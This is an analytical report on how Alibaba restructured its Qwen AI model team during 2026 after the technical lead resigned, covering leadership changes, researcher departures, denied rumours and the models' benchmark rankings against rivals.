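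The hollowed-out argument was strongest between April and July, when developers could download only the smaller Qwen3.6 models. It has been weaker since August, because Alibaba cannot take back the Qwen3.8 weights that people have already copied. But the closed Qwen4 flagship has almost 70 times as many parameters as the only open Qwen4 model, whereas Qwen3-Max has roughly four times as many as Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. Alibaba may still release a mid-sized Qwen4 model, as it did with Qwen3.8, and that would narrow the gap considerably.

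## How long did the leadership arrangement of March last?

The arrangement in Eddie Wu's letter lasted about three months. Zhou Jingren ran model development until 8 June 2026, when Wu took direct charge. By then Alibaba had moved Zhou's laboratory into a new business group and turned it into a business unit. The Qwen language models had no permanent head until late September, more than six months after Lin resigned.

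| From (2026) | Unit that developed the models | Head of the unit | Head of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Tongyi Lab, in Alibaba Cloud | Zhou Jingren | Zhou, acting |
| 16 March | Tongyi Lab, in Alibaba Token Hub | Zhou Jingren | Zhou, acting |
| 8 April | Tongyi business unit, in Alibaba Token Hub | Zhou Jingren | Probably still Zhou, acting |
| 8 June | Token Foundry, in Alibaba Token Hub | Eddie Wu | Nobody named publicly |
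| 21 September | Token Foundry, in Alibaba Token Hub | Eddie Wu | Liu Dayiheng, for language models |

Zhou answered to Wu the whole time, first because Wu ran the cloud division and then because Wu ran Alibaba Token Hub.

### Alibaba Token Hub

Wu told staff on 16 March, eleven days after his letter, that he would personally lead a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub (ATH). It combined five units: Tongyi Lab, the model-as-a-service business, Qwen, Wukong and AI Innovation (Hall, *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*). "Qwen" here meant the business behind the consumer app, while Lin's former team was part of Tongyi Lab. Alibaba was presenting Wukong, a workplace platform for companies, for the first time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Group forms Alibaba Token Hub unit* (2026).

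Alibaba gave the group the job of creating, delivering and applying tokens. A model creates tokens whenever it answers a request. The model-as-a-service business delivers them to paying customers, and products such as the Qwen app and Wukong use them to do tasks for people and companies. Alibaba could use tokens as a common measure across all three stages by tracking how many each product used, what they cost to produce and what customers paid for them.

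Sun (2026) interpreted this as a change in the purpose of research. In Sun's account, the Qwen team under Lin had worked like a separate "armory", and its technical preferences often decided what the product teams could get. In Sun's view, ATH was meant to make the laboratory part of a production line whose output Alibaba could trace and bill. The five units are consistent with this interpretation.

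On 5 March, Alibaba had denied ever judging the model team by commercial measures. Less than two weeks later, the restructuring put that team in a group organised around the unit the company uses to charge customers. The denial covered only the past, so the move did not contradict it, but the researchers now worked much closer to sales.

Zhou continued to lead Tongyi Lab and remained chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The lab had moved from the cloud division to ATH, so he had jobs in two parts of the company.

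### The technology committee of April

Wu's letter of 8 April ended that overlap. Zhou gave up the Alibaba Cloud post to Li Feifei, a specialist in databases and distributed systems (not the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li). Tongyi Lab became the Tongyi Large Model Business Unit, headed by Zhou. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reports that he also became chief AI architect on a new group technology committee under Wu.

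Chinese commentators later treated this as the start of Zhou's decline. 钛媒体's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, an opinion column from June, argues that losing the cloud post halved his responsibilities. It also argues that choosing Li, an infrastructure expert, showed that Alibaba now valued computing infrastructure above models. The second argument is weak, because a specialist in distributed systems is an ordinary choice to run a cloud company's technology.

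In April, the change looked more like a trade than a demotion. Zhou, the Qwen team's acting head, now had one job fewer, which was an obvious advantage for the team. His unit also gained status, and Chen expected it to take on more responsibility for making money from the models, which was a heavier job than running a laboratory.

### What became of the task force?

The committee had almost the same members as the Foundation Model Task Force that Wu had announced 34 days earlier.

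| Executive | Main posts before 8 April | In the task force? | Role on the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu | Chief executive of the group | Yes | Head |
| Wu Zeming | Chief technology officer of the group; chief executive of Taobao Flash Buy | Yes | Convener |
| Zhou Jingren | Head of Tongyi Lab; chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud | Yes | Chief AI architect |
| Li Feifei | Senior technologist at Alibaba Cloud | No | Responsible for cloud technology and AI infrastructure |

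Li's arrival changed less than it seems to, because the same four offices were represented in both groups. In March Zhou had represented both the model laboratory and the cloud business's technology. When he gave up the second job, the committee needed Li to cover it.

The task force and the committee also had similar purposes. The task force was supposed to coordinate resources for foundation models from across Alibaba, while the committee would allocate computing power and talent centrally. The committee had a broader remit, overseeing the whole AI strategy. It also had a convener, Wu Zeming, who was giving up his other job running Taobao Flash Buy, Alibaba's fast-delivery shopping business. He would have had limited time for the task force while he held both jobs.

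None of the reporting on these changes describes the task force meeting, making a decision or disbanding. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) lists the creation of a "foundational model support group" under 16 March, but that date is almost certainly wrong because Wu had already announced the group on 5 March. The entry is therefore not evidence that the task force was still active when ATH began.

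The committee most likely absorbed the task force, since the same executives would have had little reason to keep a smaller group that did part of the same work. The task force may have met several times before then, or not at all. The June column on 钛媒体 overstates the task force's coordinating role, claiming that the three-person group took over the foundation model business and so took some control away from Zhou.

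### Wu takes over model development

On 8 June Alibaba merged the Tongyi business unit with the Future Life Lab, an AI laboratory in its shopping business, Taobao and Tmall Group. The merged unit was called Token Foundry, and Wu led it himself. Zhou, who had run the upgraded Tongyi unit for two months, became Alibaba's chief scientist and was to set up an AI Future Research Institute for long-term research.

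Token Foundry was one of ATH's units, on the same level as the Qwen app and Wukong businesses, according to 字母榜's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). Wu therefore ran both the business group and one of its units. This removed the layer of management between the model researchers' unit and the chief executive.

The Future Life Lab brought Token Foundry two well-received models: the video model Happy Horse, which had appeared anonymously in April, and Happy Oyster, which generates virtual worlds. Zheng Bo, who had overseen the lab as chief scientist of Taobao and Tmall Group, also moved to Token Foundry. Zhang Di ran the lab day to day and had previously led development of Kling, the video model of the Chinese company Kuaishou.

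Alibaba had been developing video models in two places, Happy Horse at the Future Life Lab and Wan at Tongyi. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* suggests that the merger could reduce this overlap, but notes that Alibaba did not present it that way. Lin had tried and failed the year before to merge the Qwen team with Wan. Alibaba now had all these teams in one unit, led by its chief executive rather than a researcher.

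By then, Alibaba had a growing AI business to protect. Its AI products brought in 8.97 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”*. That was more than 30% of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers, a share they had not reached before. *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) connects Wu's direct control with the company's search for new sources of growth.

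### Was Zhou promoted or pushed aside?

Company-friendly accounts presented Zhou's new post as an honour. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) called it the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical system and a recognition of his work on Qwen. Wallstreetcn noted that he was the first person to hold it for the whole group. Many commentators, however, described the move with a Chinese phrase for a promotion that hides a demotion.

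Zhou did lose authority, as the commentators said, whatever Alibaba intended. He no longer ran the unit that developed Qwen, and the announcements gave him no say over its products or budget. They also left unclear whether he kept his place on the technology committee. He may have wanted to return to research after a difficult spring, but he has not publicly explained the move.

Within days there were reports that Zhou was leaving altogether. A tipster contacted the technology outlet Bianews on 9 and 10 June, and the rumour spread widely from about 11 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bianews published it the next morning but openly doubted it, because Alibaba had only just given Zhou his new title. 凤凰网 carried the Bianews article. Later that morning 钛媒体 relayed a report that Zhou had submitted his resignation.

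On 14 June, Alibaba told Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, that the story was purely a rumour and that people had been organising its spread online.

Some columnists did not believe the denial. The writer on 钛媒体 thought the two-day silence meant that Alibaba and Zhou were still negotiating, and a columnist on DoNews later also thought the delay was significant. But the silence lasted less than 42 hours, almost all of it over a weekend, and the columnists had no source for any negotiations. The timing also made the story easier to believe, because Alibaba had replaced the head of its workplace app DingTalk on 11 June after a former employee's long public complaint about how he managed his team.

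Zhou's later appearances support Alibaba's denial. On 10 September, nearly three months after it, he took part in a panel at a Shanghai technology conference as the group's chief scientist, according to a DoNews column that month. He may have considered resigning in June and changed his mind, but he did not leave.

### Liu Dayiheng becomes head of the language models

Zhou was missing from Alibaba's main technology event that month, the Apsara Conference, where he had presented major AI launches for three years. In 2025 he presented alone for 50 minutes, but in 2026 Alibaba divided the material among four speakers, and the online guest list did not include him.

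DoNews reported on 21 September that the conference agenda described Liu Dayiheng as head of the Qwen large language model project in Token Foundry. Two employees confirmed the appointment to Osawa. Liu had joined Alibaba in 2021, a year after finishing a doctorate at Sichuan University, and had worked on most of the main Qwen models.

Alibaba chose Liu, an insider who had voiced the team's complaints on 4 March, rather than Zhou Hao, who was rumoured to be Lin's replacement. The appointment may mostly have formalised the work Liu was already doing. The June column on 钛媒体 described him as still responsible for pre-training, post-training and coding after Alibaba set up Token Foundry.

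Liu's title covers only language models, whereas Lin's team had also built models for images, speech and robots. Liu probably reports to Wu, who runs Token Foundry, but none of the reports says so. If he does, he is one step closer to the chief executive than Lin, who reported to Wu through Zhou.

There is no sign of another leadership change since then. 凤凰网 and TechNode reported that Zhou Hao was still in his post in late November.

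### Did Alibaba split the Qwen team?

Alibaba has never announced whether it carried out the plan to divide the Qwen team by function, and the evidence is mixed. The June column on 钛媒体 treats the split as already done, but gives no date and describes none of the new groups. It also describes Liu as overseeing pre-training, post-training and coding. Both descriptions can be correct only if Liu supervised all of the separate groups.

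Yu Bowen had also been head of post-training under Lin, so Zhou Hao's holding that title does not settle the matter either. The plan differed in that the head of each stage would report separately to Zhou Jingren, and nobody below him would be responsible for the whole model.

By that test, Alibaba seems to have abandoned or reversed the plan for language models. Liu is responsible for the Qwen language models as a whole, which is closer to what Lin wanted than to what the lab's managers proposed. However, no report states that Zhou Hao answers to Liu. If he reports directly to Wu, the two main stages of training are still separate.

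The plan may have gone further for other kinds of model. In June, 字母榜 described three lines of work in Token Foundry: foundation models (which it identified with Qwen), video generation and world models. Managers had wanted to merge Qwen's image specialists with the lab's other teams, and Liu's narrower title would be consistent with such a merger. But a project covering only language models could equally exist alongside a separate Qwen image project.

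### A plan or a series of corrections?

Two columns from June present the reorganisations as parts of one plan. 字母榜 argued that Wu wanted models, infrastructure and products under a single command. 钛媒体 described a sharp turn from dispersing power to concentrating it. For most of its history Alibaba had given its businesses more freedom, most recently in 2023, when it split into six main business groups. The argument was that AI was different because every business depended on the same models, and separate efforts would waste expensive chips and scarce researchers.

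The changes support this reading, since each one brought model development closer to Wu or gave him more control over the resources it needed. Alibaba was probably also preparing ATH before Lin resigned. It could hardly have designed a group of five businesses, including one it had not yet shown to the public, in the thirteen days after he left.

The individual appointments are harder to explain as a plan. If Wu already intended in April to run model development himself, he had little reason to create a business unit for Zhou and then take it away after 61 days. Wu also left the Future Life Lab out of ATH in March and brought it in only after Happy Horse had succeeded, so he was probably reacting to an unexpected result.

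Wu most likely wanted AI under his own control but had not decided who should run the models for him. Employees gave some support to that view when they told Osawa that Liu's appointment had made the Qwen team's leadership clearer after "multiple rounds of reorganization". This suggests the leadership had been unclear to people inside the company for much of the year.

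## Did Qwen keep its researchers and its standing?

No further senior resignation from the Qwen language-model team became public between Eddie Wu's letter of 5 March and early December 2026. Alibaba also kept releasing models quickly. Qwen3.8-Max led an independent ranking in August, but in November the company's best model scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did better on both of its aims, a stable team and stronger models, than the most pessimistic forecast from March. The contribution of Wu's response is much harder to determine.

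### Where Yu Bowen went

Yu Bowen, Qwen's former head of post-training, joined ByteDance, a direct rival, within about ten days of resigning. *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026) relayed the news on 12 March. "A thousand questions" in the machine-translated title is a literal rendering of Qwen's Chinese name. KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* adds that he would oversee post-training for visual models and multimodal interaction in ByteDance's Seed team.

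ByteDance had not responded to questions when either item appeared. Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026) still listed him in the job on 10 June, but it gave his start date as 12 March, the day the news broke, so it may rely on the same reports.

Yu had probably arranged the move before Wu wrote to staff, since negotiating a senior job like this usually takes more than a week. If so, the letter came too late to keep him. None of the reports on Yu mentions a non-compete claim like the one Alibaba reportedly brought against Zhou Chang.

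### Lin's new company

In May, The Information reported that Lin was setting up a new AI laboratory and seeking a valuation of about $2 billion. On 12 August he announced on social media that he had founded Pragmatik Labs.

China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) covered the announcement the next day. The engineer, and the start-up's founder, is Lin. Company records list him as the legal representative of Yuyong (Shanghai) Technology, the start-up's main business in China. It was set up on 13 May, less than ten weeks after his last day at Alibaba.

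Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the first funding round. Tencent and the Shanghai Future Industry Fund also invested. China Daily does not report the amount raised or a valuation, so its article does not show whether investors accepted the $2 billion figure. The valuation cannot be inferred from the company's registered capital of 1.25 million yuan, which is the amount shareholders have committed to pay in and can be far less than the business is worth.

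Lin's new company, Pragmatik Labs, plans to develop AI agents that can act both in software and in the physical world, which is close to the work of the robotics team he had set up within Qwen. Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, has a stake in the company. Pragmatik Labs has ten shareholders, whom China Daily does not name. It is unclear whether Lin has hired any of his former colleagues.

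### The rumour about Zhou Hao

On 27 November the online publisher Top Huaren Kechuang She ("Top Chinese Tech Innovation Society") claimed that Zhou Hao, Yu's successor, had left Alibaba. TechNode reported that the Qwen team denied the claim that day and said it would sue. 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026) quotes the team's statement that the story was fabricated and that the article had misspelled Zhou's name, using 周浩 instead of 周昊, which sounds the same.

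The misspelling shows carelessness but does not disprove the claim. The denial is better evidence against the claim, because it concerned one named person and a departure would soon have exposed it as false. Alibaba had also denied in June that Zhou Jingren was leaving, and he was still representing the company in September. The report about Zhou Hao was therefore most likely false, at least on the day it appeared.

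The Qwen team said false information about it had appeared repeatedly, and it threatened legal action against others responsible. The threat could discourage small publishers from reporting real departures as well as from inventing them.

| Person | Role in early March 2026 | Position by December | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junyang Lin | Technical lead of Qwen | Left; founded Pragmatik Labs | Confirmed by Lin and Alibaba |
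| Yu Bowen | Head of post-training | Left; reportedly at ByteDance | Consistent news reports, but no confirmation from ByteDance |
| Kaixin Li | Contributor to Qwen3.5 | Left; next job not reported | Public farewell message |
| Several younger researchers | Not reported | Reportedly left | 36Kr, without names |
| Zhou Jingren | Head of Tongyi Lab | Alibaba's chief scientist | Company announcement; rumour of exit denied |
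| Liu Dayiheng | Head of pre-training | Head of Qwen language models | Conference agenda and two employees |
| Zhou Hao | Expected head of post-training | Head of post-training | Company denied that he had left |

### How stable was the rest of the team?

Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), published in mid-April, describes "a damaging exodus of top engineering talent" from Alibaba. The article's AI-generated digest names only Lin and Zhou Chang as having left, and Zhou Chang left in 2024. The phrase fairly describes two years of losses, but it does not establish that a second group left after Wu's letter.

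The evidence for stability is also limited. Journalists notice when a team leader resigns, but ordinary researchers can leave without any coverage, so the core Qwen team could have lost a tenth of its members unreported. Alibaba has not published a figure for how many stayed. Comparing the contributor lists in successive Qwen technical reports would give a rough count, although such lists can include people who have already left.

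Wu had also promised to recruit more outstanding people, but there is little evidence that he succeeded. According to Caixin's digest, Tencent advertised the most jobs in foundation models and often doubled salaries, while Alibaba trailed both Tencent and ByteDance in recruitment. The only prominent new researcher named in the digest is Zhou Hao. The digest credits Alibaba Token Hub with hiring him, but he joined Alibaba in January, about two months before that group existed.

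The digest dates from only six weeks after the letter, so a new recruitment effort would have had little time to work. But none of the later reports on Qwen names an outside hire as senior as Zhou Hao. The well-known video researchers who joined Token Foundry in June came from another part of Alibaba.

### Did the departures delay Qwen by six months?

In March an investor told 36Kr that Qwen could fall at least six months to a year behind "if this group really leaves", because Alibaba would have to rebuild and retrain the team (Cheng's translation). Lin and Yu left, but Liu and most of the core team apparently stayed, so the forecast was never fully tested.

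The release dates still make a six-month delay unlikely. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. If the departures had delayed it by six months, it would originally have been due in early February, before Qwen3.5. By the same reasoning, Qwen4-Max would have been due in mid-May, before Qwen3.7-Max. A delay of several weeks is possible, but confirming one would require Alibaba's internal plans.

Outside observers were more struck by the team's speed. Nusca pointed out that Qwen3.8-Max followed its predecessor by two months, while Moonshot took a year to go from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. Mehul Gupta, a data scientist at DBS Bank, wrote that the pace was "starting to look ridiculous". Nusca's comparison is somewhat unfair to Moonshot, which released Kimi K2.5 in between. Companies also choose their own version numbers, so frequent launches do not by themselves prove fast progress.

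### Usage in April

Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April, and it quickly reached first place on OpenRouter. No Qwen model had made the top five there in the week Qwen3.5 came out. Caixin's digest reports a record of 1.4 trillion tokens in a day.

The ranking is more credible than the exact figure. The same digest, citing OpenRouter, puts global token use for the entire first quarter at 16.9 trillion. At its record rate, Qwen3.6-Plus alone would have processed that many tokens in about twelve days. The 16.9 trillion figure may actually cover a week, or the software that wrote the digest may have made a different mistake.

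First place shows that many developers tried the model and sent it a lot of work. Curiosity or introductory prices may have contributed to a record set so soon after launch, and the digest does not cover how long Qwen3.6-Plus stayed first. The result still weakens the complaint from early in the year that developers who could choose any model were not choosing Qwen.

### The lead in August

When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, it said its own comparison showed the model narrowly beating Kimi K3 on key benchmarks. Independent results soon gave that claim some support.

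华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一* reports that on 6 August the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.8-Max first in the world on its Agentic Index, which measures how well a model uses tools to solve complicated problems. It scored 55.4, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The previous highest score by a Chinese model was Kimi K3's 50.1.

This was a strong result five months after Lin resigned, though it covered only one kind of ability. Alibaba's smaller models also did well. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* ranks the model first in general ability among 135 open models of similar size, with a score of 52 against a median of 9. The model used 160 million tokens on the tests, almost four times the median, so part of its advantage probably came from longer reasoning. Using that many tokens also makes it slower or more expensive to run than its size suggests.

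### Rivals move ahead in the autumn

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it overtook recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. Franzen does not list Qwen among them, which suggests that other companies had already passed Qwen3.8-Max.

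Artificial Analysis then changed the index, which makes the autumn scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the model's score as 55 on 23 October. Four days later, it scored 46 on version 5 of the index. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model, scored 58 on both versions, so the change of tests widened the gap between the two models from 3 points to 12. Version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

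TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's new flagship, scored 43. This figure matches the new scale, because it puts Qwen4-Max three points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is nine points below the August score of Alibaba's small model Qwen3.8-27B, but because the scale changed, that gap doesn't show that the flagship is worse.

| Model | Developer | Score on version 5 | Weights |
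|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | Open since 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 | Open |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 scored highest in late October among models whose weights were already available. Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, so the open version of that model must have scored lower, unless the firm had not tested it. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored well above DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models, but developers could not download it.

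Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests, EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports. The claim is compatible with Qwen4-Max's lower overall score, since coding makes up only a quarter of the index. Alibaba also chose which coding results to publicise. In the October tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding benchmarks.

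By December, Moonshot clearly led the developers of open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and was 93 days behind by this measure. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka's text does not mention Qwen, but Kimi's lead means that every open Qwen model in the comparison scored below 337.

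Raschka, 华尔街见闻 and TecStudio all used scores from Artificial Analysis, so nearly all the independent evidence about Qwen's performance after March comes from one firm, whose choice of tests affects the result. Qwen kept a stronger position in downloads, where The Next Web still ranked it first among open models in August. However, cumulative downloads include several years of older models, so Qwen's total would fall behind only slowly if developers started to prefer a competitor.

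### What management's response contributed

The spring results are mostly evidence about the team Lin had led. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus 30 days after he resigned, and a large model usually takes months to develop, so the team must have done much of the work before he left. The OpenRouter record therefore provides little evidence about Wu's task force.

Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are better tests of the reorganised team, but much else had changed by then. Alibaba was spending far more on computing equipment, partly under a plan that predated the resignation, and Wu had replaced the March leadership arrangement. The August result could reflect any of these changes or research that began under Lin. The weaker position in November is also hard to interpret, because a model can improve and still lose its place if a competitor improves more.

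The effect of Wu's intervention is also hard to judge because there is no identical team that lost its leader without getting help from the chief executive. The nearest comparison is the departure of Zhou Chang and his colleagues in 2024. Qwen went on to release Qwen3 and become the most widely used family of open models, without any reported intervention like Wu's.

That case suggests Qwen might have recovered in 2026 anyway, although competition was much stronger by then. In both years an experienced researcher on the team was ready to take over, Lin in 2024 and Liu in 2026, and this may have affected the models more than anything in Wu's letter.
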